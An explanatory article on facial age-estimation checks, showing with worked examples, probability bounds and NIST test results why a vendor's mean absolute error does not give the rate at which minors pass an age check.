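# Why mean absolute error does not give the probability that an age check admits a minor

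## How a face-based age check decides, and the two ways it can be wrong

Facial age estimation uses software to judge roughly how old a person is from a photograph of their face. It is one form of age assurance, which means any method of establishing that someone is above or below a certain age, including checking identity documents and drawing inferences from online behaviour. Websites use facial age estimation to keep children away from pornography and other restricted material, and a shop could use it before selling alcohol. It differs from face recognition, which compares two photographs to find out who someone is. Age estimation needs only one photograph and returns a number of years, after which the operator can delete the picture. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), which reports tests of such software at the US National Institute of Standards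 and Technology (NIST), draws this distinction.

In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom enforces age checks under the Online Safety Act 2023. According to its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), users completed more than 69 million checks of all kinds on a sample of 32 services between July and December 2025, a 23-fold increase on the previous six months.

Companies that sell face-based checks usually advertise their accuracy as a mean absolute error, the average number of years by which their age estimates are off. A regulator needs a different quantity, which is how often the check lets in someone who is too young. Following one person through a check shows why the two differ.

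### From photograph to decision

Carla is 17 and wants to visit a website that is legally restricted to people 18 and over. The site offers her a face check. Persona, a company that sells such checks, describes the usual steps. Carla takes a selfie, and software checks the lighting, the blur and the size of her face, prompting her to adjust the camera if the picture is poor. Her phone then sends the picture to a neural network, which returns an estimated age. Rescorla and Cooper (2025) explain in *New York Office of the Attorney General's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE)*, their comments on a proposed New York rule, that the model assigns a probability to each possible age, and many systems report only the most probable one. The true age may still be quite likely to be higher or lower.

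Suppose the estimate for Carla is 25. The website compares it with a fixed number called the challenge age, which it has set at 25. Anyone whose estimate is at or above the challenge age passes without showing anything else, so Carla gets in. People with lower estimates must go through a further check, such as showing an identity document.

If her estimate had been 24, the site would have asked for more evidence without deciding that she was a minor. Many adults get the same request. Sometimes the picture is too poor for the software to return an estimate at all. Rescorla and Cooper warn that an operator can claim a high "success rate" by counting every check that returns an answer, even a wrong one.

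A second selfie might have given Carla a different result. In its 2024 test, NIST reported that all six algorithms' age estimates for a 58-year-old staff member varied by a few years from frame to frame as he changed his expression and took off his glasses in front of a phone camera. For someone whose estimates are close to the challenge age, passing the check could depend on when the photo is taken.

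Some software outputs only whether a person is over a given age, not an estimate of their age. Its error can't be measured in years, but it can still admit a minor or reject an adult.

### Why the challenge age is higher than the legal age

The buffer is the challenge age $T$ minus the legal age $L$. On Carla's website, $T = 25$ and $L = 18$, so the buffer is seven years.

The idea comes from British shops, where the Retail of Alcohol Standards Group (RASG), a body of alcohol retailers, launched a scheme in 2006 under which staff asked for proof of age from any customer who looked under 21. The legal limit was 18, but staff cannot guess ages exactly, and RASG's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the extra years a "buffer zone". In 2009 the shops raised the threshold to 25, while pubs and restaurants generally stayed at 21. According to the WSTA, the trade association for wine and spirits,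 shop workers had asked for a higher margin of error, partly because an illegal sale had serious consequences for the person at the till. The legal age stayed at 18, so an adult who looks under 25 can still buy alcohol after showing proof of age.

Age-estimation software can misjudge ages as cashiers do, and operators use the same remedy, a challenge age set above the legal age. Hanaoka and colleagues describe a challenge age of 25 as common where the legal age is 18. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) recommends a challenge age wherever a service relies on age estimation, with its level based on the errors found in testing. For example, it suggests a challenge age of 25 for a method with a significant risk of misjudging a 17-year-old by seven years. (The guidance calls this a buffer of 8 years, although 25 is 7 years above 18; the drafters may have counted from 17.)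 Ofcom later found that some services had not followed important steps in its guidance, such as using a challenge age.

With the buffer, the software must make a larger mistake for a minor to pass. A person of true age $a$ passes only if the software overestimates their age by at least $T - a$ years. With $T = 25$, someone who has just turned 17 needs an overestimate of at least eight years, and someone who has just turned 14 needs at least eleven. With no buffer, an overestimate of one year is enough for the 17-year-old.

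### Measuring the mistakes

An evaluator tests the software on photographs of people whose true ages are known. The table shows an invented test of six people, three of them minors, with a legal age of 18 and a challenge age of 25.

| Person | True age | Estimated age | Signed error | Absolute error | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asha | 14 | 13 | −1 | 1 | Further check |
| Ben | 16 | 19 | +3 | 3 | Further check |
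| Carla | 17 | 25 | +8 | 8 | Passes: false positive |
| Dan | 19 | 20 | +1 | 1 | Further check: false negative |
| Elif | 24 | 23 | −1 | 1 | Further check: false negative |
| Frank | 40 | 36 | −4 | 4 | Passes |

The signed error is the estimated age minus the true age, so it is positive when the software makes a person too old. If $a_k$ is the true age of person $k$ and $\hat a_k$ the estimate, the signed error is $e_k = \hat a_k - a_k$. Its average over all $N$ people is the mean error:

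$$\text{ME} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} e_k = \frac{-1+3+8+1-1-4}{6} = +1.0 \text{ year}$$

The mean error measures bias, a general tendency to guess too high or too low. It is a poor measure of accuracy, since an overestimate of ten years and an underestimate of ten years cancel out. The mean absolute error (MAE) prevents this by dropping the signs before averaging, as Yoti's *Age Estimation White Paper* (2025), from another seller of face-based checks, explains to its readers:

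$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} |e_k| = \frac{1+3+8+1+1+4}{6} = 3.0 \text{ years}$$

Neither average depends on the legal age or the challenge age. The two error rates do, because they count decisions instead of years.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people under the legal age whose estimate is at or above the challenge age. These are the minors who pass. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people of legal age whose estimate is below the challenge age, and who therefore face a further check. Hanaoka and colleagues write both with a step function $H(x)$, which equals 1 when $x$ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. It turns each estimate into a pass or a stop:

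$$\text{FPR}(T) = \frac{1}{N_{\text{minors}}}\sum_{a_k < L} H(\hat a_k - T) \qquad \text{FNR}(T) = 1 - \frac{1}{N_{\text{adults}}}\sum_{a_k \ge L} H(\hat a_k - T)$$

Carla is the only one of the three minors who passes, so the FPR is 1/3. The check rejects Dan and Elif, two of the three adults, so the FNR is 2/3. The FPR is calculated only over minors and the FNR only over adults, so adding more adults to the test would not change the FPR.

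Elif counts as an error even though the software missed her age by only one year and was right that she is under 25. Hanaoka and colleagues considered leaving out adults between the legal age and the challenge age, since such people should expect to show proof. They decided against it because the challenge policy exists only to make up for imperfect technology, so the inconvenience should count against the technology. Persona defines a false negative more narrowly. In its example, the legal age is 21 and the challenge age is 30, and the only false negative is a person over 30 whom the software takes for someone under 21. By that definition, the invented test has no false negatives.

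The word "positive" is more confusing, because some authors use it in the opposite sense. The glossary to Ofcom's 2025 guidance defines a false positive as an adult mistaken for someone under 18, and a false negative as a minor mistaken for an adult. These definitions suit software meant to find children, which is how *Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors* (2025) frames the task. New York's rules on addictive social media feeds follow the NIST convention and limit the "false positive rate" among minors, according to Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect*. A claim of "1% false positives" could therefore mean that one minor in a hundred gets in, or that one adult in a hundred gets stopped. Rescorla and Cooper urged New York to write "false accept" and "false reject" instead, which would remove the ambiguity.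 From here on, "false positive" means a minor who passes and "false negative" means an adult who faces a further check, whatever terms the source used.

### What happens when the challenge age moves

Here are the same six estimates under four different challenge ages.

| Challenge age | Minors who pass | FPR | Adults who face a further check | FNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | Ben, Carla | 2/3 | None | 0 |
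| 21 | Carla | 1/3 | Dan | 1/3 |
| 25 | Carla | 1/3 | Dan, Elif | 2/3 |
| 28 | None | 0 | Dan, Elif | 2/3 |

Raising the challenge age can only remove people from the group that passes, so the FPR must fall or stay the same and the FNR must rise or stay the same. The rates move in jumps here because there are only six people, but they move fairly smoothly in a test with thousands of photographs. Hanaoka and colleagues found the same trade-off in all six algorithms they tested. The MAE is 3.0 years in every row of the table because nobody's estimate has changed.

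An operator who cared only about stopping minors could set the challenge age at 40 and stop nearly all of them, but this would also send most young adults to the further check. An adult with a passport to hand can complete that check in a minute or two. But Rescorla and Cooper cite a 2020 US survey in which about 15% of people aged 18 and 19, and 4% to 5% of those aged 20 to 29, had no valid government photo ID. If the only further check is a document check, some of these adults cannot get in at all.

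### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"How accurate is it?" can mean at least three things, and each has a different answer even in the invented test at a challenge age of 25.

The estimates are off by 3.0 years on average, which is the MAE. This average covers everyone in the test, including 40-year-old Frank, whose four-year error does not affect whether children get in.

The FPR for a single year of age is $P(\hat a \ge T \mid a = x)$, the probability that a person of age $x$ gets an estimate of at least $T$ and so passes. NIST (2026) reports it for individual algorithms as FPR($x$, $y$), the proportion of $x$-year-olds whose estimated age is at least $y$. In the invented test, the only 17-year-old passes and the two younger minors do not. An FPR for all minors together depends on how many minors of each age are in the test. Adding two more 14-year-olds who are rejected, as Asha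 is, would lower it from 1/3 to 1/5 with no change in the software.

The share of people who pass that are minors is $P(a < L \mid \hat a \ge T)$, which reverses the condition used in the FPR. One of the two people who pass, Carla and Frank, is a minor, so this share is 1/2, although the FPR is 1/3. The share depends on how many adults and how many minors try to get in, which the software does not determine.

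Companies usually report mean absolute error (MAE) in public. Persona calls it "the primary metric" for reporting the accuracy of age estimation software. ROC (2026), an American developer, announced in a headline that it ranked first for MAE on police mugshots. Companies have fair reasons to report MAE. It is a single number, in years, that anyone can understand, and people can use it to compare two algorithms before anyone has settled on a legal age or a challenge age. *Facial Age Estimation* (Guest, Lievens and colleagues, 2025) separates tests of how well a model predicts ages from tests of how well a system decides at a threshold.

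NIST's evaluators use MAE as their primary measure of accuracy for age estimation. But for checks against an age limit, Hanaoka and colleagues write that it is "not an appropriate metric", because it does not measure how many estimates are large overestimates. A minor like Carla passes only if the check greatly overestimates her age.

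## What the mathematics allows an average error to say

The mean absolute error (MAE) does put a limit on the false positive rate (FPR) at a given age, but a loose one.

If the challenge age is 25 and the software's mean absolute error for people who are exactly 17 is 2 years, its false positive rate for them can be anything from 0 to 25%.

### One tail against the whole distribution

Subtracting the true age $a$ from both sides of the passing condition, $\hat a \ge T$, gives the FPR in terms of the signed error $e$:

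$$\text{FPR}(a) = P(\hat a \ge T \mid a) = P(e \ge T - a \mid a)$$

For the 17-year-olds, the probability of admission is $P(e \ge 8)$, the share of errors in the upper tail of the distribution. This probability is the same whether the other errors are zero or plus five.

The MAE does depend on those other errors. For people of one age it is the expected size of the error, which equals an area:

$$\text{MAE}(a) = E\big(|e| \,\big|\, a\big) = \int_0^\infty \big[P(e \ge t \mid a) + P(e \le -t \mid a)\big]\,dt$$

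An error of three years in either direction counts in the bracket for every $t$ from 0 to 3, so it adds 3 to the area. The first term in the bracket is the FPR the software would have if people needed an overestimate of $t$ years to pass. The MAE adds up this rate over every possible $t$, along with the matching rate for underestimates. A regulator needs only the first term at $t = 8$. Many curves enclose the same area but have different heights at that point.

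Suppose the software estimates every 17-year-old at 15. Each error is two years, so the MAE is 2, and nobody passes. Now suppose it gets three-quarters of them exactly right and estimates the rest at 25. The MAE is $\tfrac34 \times 0 + \tfrac14 \times 8 = 2$ again, but a quarter of them pass.

No software with this MAE can do worse than 25%. Everyone whose error is eight years or more contributes at least 8 to the sum of the errors. If more than a quarter of the people had such errors, the average would be above 2 even if everyone else's estimate were perfect. This argument is Markov's inequality:

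$$\text{FPR}(a) \;\le\; P\big(|e| \ge T-a \,\big|\, a\big) \;\le\; \frac{\text{MAE}(a)}{T-a} = \frac{2}{8} = 25\%$$

Every value in between is also possible. For example, the FPR is 10% if the age estimates are eight years too high for a tenth of the people and one and a third years too low for the rest.

The limit is too weak to be a useful guarantee. Lowering it to 1% for 17-year-olds would require an MAE of 0.08 years, or about a month. The lowest MAE that Hanaoka and colleagues report for people aged 18 to 24 is 1.9 years. With an MAE of 2 years, the challenge age would have to be 217 to give the same 1% limit.

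A product with a lower MAE can also have a higher FPR. Software that is exact for seven people in eight and eight years too high for the eighth has an MAE of 1 and an FPR of 12.5%. If software instead makes everyone five years too young, its MAE is 5 but it admits none of the 17-year-olds, though it would also send many adults to a further check. These examples are invented extremes, but some real algorithms also rank in the opposite order on MAE and FPR when NIST measures both.

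### Overestimates and underestimates count the same

If the software that estimates a quarter of the 17-year-olds at 25 estimated that quarter at 9 instead, its FPR would drop from 25% to 0. Every absolute error would stay the same, and so would every statistic calculated from those errors, such as their median or the share of estimates within two years of the true age.

Overestimating a 17-year-old's age by eight years lets a minor in, while underestimating it by eight years doesn't change the outcome, because the person would have faced a further check anyway. A developer can therefore improve the MAE without reducing the number of minors admitted. Suppose a system overestimates the ages of one-eighth of 17-year-olds by eight years, underestimates another eighth by eight years, and is exact for the rest. The MAE is 2 years and the FPR is 12.5%. If the developer corrects all the underestimates,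 the MAE halves to 1 year but the FPR is still 12.5%.

### The shape of the tail

Real errors vary in size rather than all being exactly eight years. Small errors are more common than large ones, and the FPR depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Two standard error distributions give quite different FPRs for the same MAE.

In a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with its centre at zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected absolute error is

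$$\text{MAE} = 2\int_0^\infty \frac{x}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

An MAE of 2 therefore means $\sigma = 2\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 2.51$ years. An overestimate of eight years is $8/2.51 \approx 3.19$ standard deviations above zero, and a normal variable exceeds that value about 0.07% of the time.

The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails. Its density is $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|x|/b}$, and its MAE is simply $b$. With $b = 2$,

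$$P(e \ge 8) = \int_8^\infty \frac{1}{4}\, e^{-x/2}\,dx = \tfrac12 e^{-4} \approx 0.9\%$$

Out of 100,000 17-year-olds, about 70 would pass in the normal case and about 920 in the Laplace case. A vendor could still advertise the Laplace software as slightly more accurate, because 63% of its estimates are within two years of the true age, compared with 58% in the normal case.

Both curves are natural choices because developers commonly train such models to minimise either the squared error or the absolute error. As *Neural Regression For Scale-Varying Targets* (2022) explains, minimising the squared error amounts to assuming normal errors, and minimising the absolute error amounts to assuming Laplace errors. But a model trained either way can make errors on new faces that follow neither curve.

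Chemists have run into the same problem with real data. Pernot, Huang and Savin (2020), in *Impact of non-normal error distributions on the benchmarking and ranking*, compared ways of calculating the energy that holds a molecule together, using 6,211 molecules. A machine-learning model had an MAE of 1.26 kilocalories per mole, slightly lower than the 1.31 for MP2, an established method from quantum chemistry. The machine-learning model also had 65% of its errors below one kilocalorie per mole, against 46% for MP2. But its worst 5% of errors were above 4.7, while the worst 5% for MP2 were above about 3.3, so MP2 was the better choice for avoiding large errors despite its higher MAE.

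Training could give age-estimation software a long-tailed error distribution. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for India's identity programme, Aadhaar, that flags people whose faces do not match their declared age. Some birth dates in the training data are wrong, and the developers did not want the model to learn from them, so as training goes on, the penalty shifts from squared error to a formula that levels off for large errors. By the end, an error of twelve years is penalised hardly more than one of eight. This is a sensible defence against bad records, but late in training, shrinking the errors that would let a minor through barely reduces the penalty.

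### Averaging over ages

A headline MAE often covers a wide range of ages, and then even Markov's 25% limit disappears. Suppose that 5% of the people in a test are 17 and the other 95% are adults. The software overestimates every 17-year-old by eight years, so all of them pass. For the adults its average error is about 1.68 years. The overall MAE is

$$0.05 \times 8 + 0.95 \times 1.68 \approx 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.0 \text{ years}$$

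The same example works with younger children. If the minors were all 14, each would need an overestimate of eleven years, and the adults' average error would have to be 1.53 years to keep the overall average at 2 years.

More generally, if 17-year-olds make up a share $p$ of the test, Markov's inequality guarantees only that their FPR is at most $2/(8p)$, which is 100% or more when $p$ is a quarter or less. With 5% minors, every minor could pass even if the overall MAE were 0.4 years, far better than any current software achieves on adults. An MAE from a test without minors, such as the one for ages 18 to 24 in Hanaoka and colleagues' main table, puts no limit on the FPR.

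There is reason to expect software to be somewhat better on adults than on teenagers. Suppose a face could equally well belong to someone aged 17 or 27. Software designed to minimise squared error does best by guessing 22, which is too high for the 17-year-old and too low for the 27-year-old. Across a population, such guesses pull estimates toward the middle, overestimating the ages of young people and underestimating those of old people.

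Athar and colleagues found this pattern in all seven sets of public photographs and identity records for which they broke down the bias. The table gives the mean signed error, in years, for four of them, after separate training on each.

| Photographs | All ages | Under 20 | 60 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgeDB (celebrities) | −0.08 | +4.77 | −3.74 |
| CACD2000 (celebrities) | −0.91 | +5.78 | −8.82 |
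| MORPH2 (police mugshots) | −0.03 | +0.82 | −3.51 |
| Indian identity records | −0.33 | +0.30 | −2.23 |

On AgeDB the software's overall bias is only about a month, but it overestimates the age of people under 20 by almost five years on average. That is more than half of the eight years a 17-year-old needs to pass. On the mugshots the overall bias is just as small, but the average overestimate for under-20s is less than one year. The larger AgeDB figures may not carry over to selfies, because make-up and lighting make celebrity photographs an unusual test. Even so, the comparison shows that we can infer very little about teenagers from an overall bias near zero.

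The MAE also varies with age. On the Indian records it was 2.94 years overall, but 0.75 for children up to 5, 2.07 for people aged 15 to 20 and about 3.76 for those between 55 and 65. In the same test, the software judged 21.4% of people aged 60 or more to be under 60. Athar and colleagues conclude that "aggregate MAE does not predict behaviour at an eligibility threshold".

An FPR can also hide differences between ages. In their test, 5.67% of under-18s got an estimate of 18 or more, but those under-18s included babies, whom the software hardly ever takes for adults. The rate for 17-year-olds alone must have been higher. The chance of passing varies even within a single year of age. Someone about to turn 18 needs an overestimate of seven years instead of eight, which raises the chance from 0.07% to 0.26% if errors are normally distributed with an MAE of 2 years.

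### Averaging over groups

People of the same age also differ in sex, ethnicity and other traits that affect the face. Suppose one in ten 17-year-olds belongs to a group whose ages the software always overestimates by eight years, and its MAE for the rest is 1.33 years. The MAE for all 17-year-olds is then $0.1 \times 8 + 0.9 \times 1.33 \approx 2$ years. Everyone in the smaller group passes the check, and possibly nobody else does.

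A milder difference between the groups can also have a large effect. Suppose the errors are normal and unbiased in both groups, but the MAE is 4 years in the smaller group and 1.78 in the larger one, so the overall MAE is again 2 years. The FPR is 5.5% in the smaller group and less than 0.02% in the larger. The overall FPR is about 0.57%, eight times the figure for a single normal distribution with the same MAE, and nearly all the minors who pass come from the smaller group. Mixing the groups therefore gives the overall error distribution a heavier tail, even though the errors within each group are normal.

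Hanaoka and colleagues point out that the overall MAE hides variation across sex and ethnicity. Publishing a separate MAE for each group shows this variation, but it does not give the difference in FPR. On the Indian records, the MAE was 2.79 years for men and 3.10 for women, a gap of about 0.3 years. In the case of the 17-year-olds, the same gap would separate groups with MAEs of 1.85 and 2.15. The second group's FPR would be about five times the first's if the errors are normal, but less than twice the first's if they are Laplace. Athar and colleagues make the same point about their own data and recommend checking fairness by comparing decisions instead of average errors. Their test set contained only 42 images of transgender people, too few to report on.

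An age-estimation algorithm can consistently overestimate one person's age. Hanaoka and colleagues ran such algorithms on 1,991 daily self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, taken at various ages between 20 and 43. All six algorithms in the original test tended to overestimate his age, by around five years, and very few photographs gave an underestimate. The algorithms presumably overestimate some teenagers' ages in the same way. An FPR of 10% could mean that each 17-year-old has a one-in-ten chance of passing on each attempt, or that one in ten of them passes every time and the others never do.

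### What the bias and the spread add

An obvious remedy is to publish more statistics. The ICO's *Measurement of age assurance technologies*, which the Age Check Certification Scheme prepared for the UK's data protection regulator, recommends the MAE and the standard deviation "taken together". Its sequel, *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies* from the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, suggests a headline accuracy figure for yes-or-no decisions, with the MAE and standard deviation in an accompanying statement.

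The standard deviation in question (SD) is the spread of the absolute errors around the MAE. NIST uses the same definition, and Hanaoka and colleagues treat the SD as secondary because software can have a low SD while consistently judging people too old or too young. It is easy to confuse with the spread of the signed errors, but a short calculation links the two. Squaring an error removes its sign, so $e^2 = |e|^2$. The average of a squared quantity is its mean squared plus its variance. Applying this to $|e|$ and then to $e$ gives

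$$E(e^2) = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{SD}^2 = (\text{mean error})^2 + \text{Var}(e)$$

$$\text{Var}(e) = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{SD}^2 - (\text{mean error})^2$$

The published MAE, standard deviation (SD) of the absolute errors, and bias determine the spread of the signed errors. If the 17-year-olds have an MAE of 2 years, an SD of 2 years and no bias, the variance of the signed errors is $4 + 4 - 0 = 8$, and their SD is about 2.83 years.

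Cantelli's inequality then limits a single tail. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, it says that the chance of a value of $v$ or more is at most $1/(1+v^2)$. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, give a one-line proof, which is easy to follow in years. Add 1 to every error and square the result. Anyone with an error of eight or more now has a value of at least $9^2 = 81$. The average over everyone is the variance plus $1^2$, because the errors average zero. Hence

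$$P(e \ge 8) \le \frac{E\big((e+1)^2\big)}{81} = \frac{8+1}{81} = \frac19 \approx 11\%$$

This bound is lower than 25%, but still about 150 times the figure for normal errors. The MAE can tighten it slightly. The absolute errors have a mean and an SD of two years, so an error of eight years is three SDs above the mean, and the same inequality gives $1/(1+3^2) = 10\%$.

An example shows that the 10% maximum can be reached. Suppose the age estimates are eight years too high for 10% of the 17-year-olds, who therefore pass, one and a third years too high for 15%, and one and a third years too low for 75%. The MAE is 2 years, the SD is about 2.83 years and the mean error is zero. All three statistics are the same if half the estimates are exact, a quarter are four years too high and a quarter are four years too low, but then nobody passes. The Laplace distribution with an MAE of 2 and no bias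 also has an SD of about 2.83, and its FPR is 0.9%.

Even without the SD, the mean error helps bound the FPR. The MAE is the sum of the contributions from overestimates and underestimates, and the mean error is the first minus the second, so overestimates contribute (MAE + mean error)/2. If the MAE is 2 years and the mean error is zero, overestimates contribute 1 year. Markov's inequality then limits the FPR to 1/8 when a false positive requires an overestimate of at least 8 years. If the mean error is instead −2 years, there are no overestimates and the FPR is zero.

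Assumptions about the shape of the error distribution lower the limit further. Ion and colleagues prove that if the distribution has a single peak, Cantelli's limit falls to 4/9 of its value. If the distribution is also symmetric, the limit is lower still.

| What is known about errors at age 17 | Upper limit on the FPR |
| --- | --- |
| MAE = 2 | 25% |
| MAE = 2, no bias | 12.5% |
| MAE = 2, no bias, SD = 2 | 10% |
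| The same, with a single peak | 4.9% |
| The same, with a single peak and symmetry | 2.8% |

The lower limit is zero in every row. A single peak is a plausible assumption for a fairly uniform group, but a group whose ages the software consistently overestimates could create a second peak, and that is the situation a regulator would want to find out about. All these limits also require statistics for 17-year-olds alone and don't hold for figures that combine all ages.

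### When the MAE would be enough

A developer could fairly reply that these examples are contrived. Nobody sells software that is exact for three-quarters of teenagers and eight years out for the rest. If the errors are normal and unbiased, the MAE does determine the FPR:

$$\text{FPR}(a) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T-a}{\text{MAE}(a)\sqrt{\pi/2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The formula is correct, and under its assumptions a lower MAE always means fewer minors passing. Those assumptions matter because the same MAE can come from a small bias with a wide spread or a large bias with a narrow one, and the chance of a large error differs between the two (Pernot and Savin, 2018, *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods*).

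The formula must use the MAE for the age in question. The developer can make this easy to check by publishing the MAE for 17-year-olds and the number of people in the test.

The errors at that age must also average zero. If their mean is +1 year and the MAE is still 2, the standard deviation falls to 2.29 and the FPR rises from 0.07% to 0.11%. With a mean of −1, the FPR is about 0.004%. A fairly small test can measure this bias. With 400 people aged 17 and a standard deviation of 2.5 years, the standard error of the mean is $2.5/\sqrt{400} = 0.125$ years, so a bias of one year would be obvious. The test must also measure the bias separately for each sex and ethnic group, since biases in opposite directions cancel out in the overall mean.

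Normality is harder to establish. Pernot and colleagues recommend several checks, including the Shapiro-Wilk test, which measures how closely a sample follows a bell curve and needs about 100 observations to be reliable. They also plot the sorted errors against the values a normal distribution would produce, and calculate skewness, which measures asymmetry, and kurtosis, which is high when there are many extreme values.

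Published figures allow a cruder check of whether errors are normal. If errors are normal and unbiased, the SD of the absolute errors is $\sqrt{\pi/2 - 1} \approx 0.76$ times the MAE, and any bias makes this ratio smaller. A higher ratio therefore rules out a normal distribution, biased or not. In Hanaoka and colleagues' results for 18- to 24-year-olds photographed in immigration offices, the ratio is above 0.76 for 31 of 33 algorithms, though rounding could explain the excess for three of these. The figures combine seven years of age and both sexes, so the high ratios may come from mixing groups with different error distributions instead of from long tails within each group. Either way, using these MAEs in the formula would mean assuming a normal distribution, which most of the algorithms' errors do not have.

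Even a convincing result in these checks would not establish the FPR, because the checks depend mostly on the bulk of the errors and the FPR depends on the rare large ones. Suppose 99% of 17-year-olds have normal errors with an MAE of 1.94, and the software makes the remaining 1% eight years too old. The overall MAE is 2.0. A sample of 100 people would contain about one of the bad cases, and the tester might dismiss it as the result of a blurred photograph. But the FPR is about 1.05%, roughly fifteen times what the formula predicts. To rule this out, the tester would need to test many more 17-year-olds and measure the FPR directly, as the proportion whose estimated ages are at least eight years too high.

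### What to publish instead

The most complete answer is the distribution of signed errors at each age. For 17-year-olds, this would be a curve of the share of people whose age the software overestimates by at least one year, two years and so on. A regulator could read the FPR for any challenge age off the curve, at eight years for Challenge 25 or eleven years for Challenge 28. The curve must keep the signs of the errors, unlike the similar curve of absolute errors that Pernot and Savin recommend to chemists, for whom both directions usually matter.

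If the legal age and the challenge age are already fixed, the FPR at each age is enough, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. Some of the simpler statistics that Guest and colleagues list can also help if the developer reports them for a single age. For example, if 98% of estimates for 17-year-olds are less than eight years from the true age, at most 2% of 17-year-olds can pass a challenge age of 25.

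Measuring a small FPR directly takes many photographs. Pernot and Savin give the standard error of a measured proportion $p$ as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, so a true rate of 0.9% in a test of 1,000 people has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. If none of the 1,000 passes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to test about 3,000 people aged 17 and have none pass.

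The recorded ages must also be correct. Athar and colleagues note that their reference ages are self-declared, which is a problem because their project is meant to catch false declarations. If one "17-year-old" in a thousand is really a 30-year-old whose age the software estimates correctly, the measured FPR rises by 0.1 percentage points, which is more than the rate in the normal case. The same wrong records add only about 0.01 years to the MAE.

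## NIST measured both numbers on the same photographs

NIST runs dozens of age-estimation algorithms on the same photographs and publishes the mean absolute error (MAE) and the false positive rate (FPR) for the same people. In one comparison, two algorithms' estimates for teenage boys are off by about three and a half years on average, but one algorithm admits eight times as many of those boys as the other.

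### How NIST tests the software

NIST first tested age estimation in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Age Estimation Algorithms* (Ngan and Grother, 2014), running software from five companies and a university on over seven million photographs, most of them from visa applications. An algorithm from Cognitec had the lowest MAE, 4.3 years, but another Cognitec algorithm, with an MAE of 4.5 years, was best at checking whether someone was at least 21. Even with that second algorithm, a 17-year-old had a 29% chance of passing for 21. It also had the lower MAE for people under 18, at 2.6 years against 3.0, so comparing the two on that age group alone would have identified the one that was better at the age check.

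NIST called for new algorithms in September 2023 and received six. Hanaoka and colleagues published the results in May 2024 and have updated them many times. The test is still open and free to developers anywhere, and each can submit a new algorithm every four months. The comparisons below come from the August 2025 edition, which covers 33 algorithms.

On the visa photographs from 2014, the lowest MAE has fallen from 4.3 years to 2.6. But none of the 33 algorithms was closer to the true age than the 2014 leader on more than about two-thirds of the photographs. So an algorithm can have a much lower average error and still do worse on many individual faces.

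Each developer sends NIST a compiled program, which NIST runs on its own computers without asking how it works, a method called black-box testing. *FATE*, a set of conference slides (Hanaoka, 2025), describes the photographs as "sequestered", meaning that NIST keeps them from the developers. Developers therefore can't train their models on the test photographs, as they could if the collection were public.

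The main test uses about eleven million photographs from four US government sources.

| Set | Photographs | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visa | 6.2 million | Visa applicants at US consulates in Mexico |
| Border | 2.7 million | Webcams at US border crossings |
| Mugshot | 1.5 million | US police bookings, with nobody under 17 |
| Application | 1.1 million | Interviews at US immigration offices |

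The Application and Border photographs matter most here because they include teenagers from many countries and come with exact dates of birth. Staff take the Application photographs with dedicated lighting and a plain background, and people face the camera without glasses. For the Border photographs, an officer under time pressure points a webcam at the traveller. Heads are often turned, a bright background can leave the face dark, and the eyes average only 38 pixels apart.

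Neither set consists of selfies. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test live sessions in which a person can try again, and they did not measure the effect of disguises or make-up. They tested prototypes, which may differ from the products on sale. The FPR on a real website could therefore be higher or lower than NIST reports.

NIST sets no pass mark, because different uses need different levels of accuracy. A company that advertises a NIST test has shown that it took part and that anyone can look up its results, but not that its software met a standard.

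### MAE as a general measure

Hanaoka and colleagues use MAE as their primary measure for age estimation but reject it for checks against an age limit, because deciding whether someone is old enough is a different task.

Some uses need only the estimated age. The report's examples include collecting statistics on the ages of cinema visitors, choosing an advertisement to suit the viewer, and checking that a passport photograph is recent. For cinema statistics, mistaking a 17-year-old for 25 is no worse than mistaking a 33-year-old for 25. Both errors are eight years, so mean absolute error, which treats them alike, is a reasonable summary. But at the entrance to an adult website, only the first error admits a minor.

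In the slides, Hanaoka calls MAE a "generic performance indicator" and lists the FPR at a challenge age among the measures for specific applications. Hanaoka also notes that errors can be asymmetric, which MAE does not show.

### Similar averages, different error rates

The most useful comparison covers people aged 14 to 17 with a challenge age of 25. Hanaoka and colleagues give both the MAE and the FPR for these minors, so errors on adults don't affect the MAE. Each algorithm's name combines its developer's name and a serial number.

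| Photographs | Algorithm | MAE (years) | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application, boys | roc-001 | 3.6 | 1.3% |
| Application, boys | unissey-001 | 3.4 | 10.7% |
| Application, girls | cyberlink-001 | 3.7 | 2.3% |
| Application, girls | unissey-001 | 3.7 | 12.7% |
| Border, boys | roc-001 | 4.1 | 2.9% |
| Border, boys | yoti-002 | 2.7 | 6.7% |
| Border, girls | roc-001 | 4.5 | 6.2% |
| Border, girls | youverse-000 | 4.5 | 14.3% |

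A buyer who went by MAE would slightly prefer unissey-001 to roc-001 for the Application photographs of boys, and would admit about eight times as many minors as with roc-001. A buyer who used the formula for normal, unbiased errors would make the same mistake, because for a 17-year-old it predicts an FPR of 3.0% with an MAE of 3.4 years and 3.8% with an MAE of 3.6.

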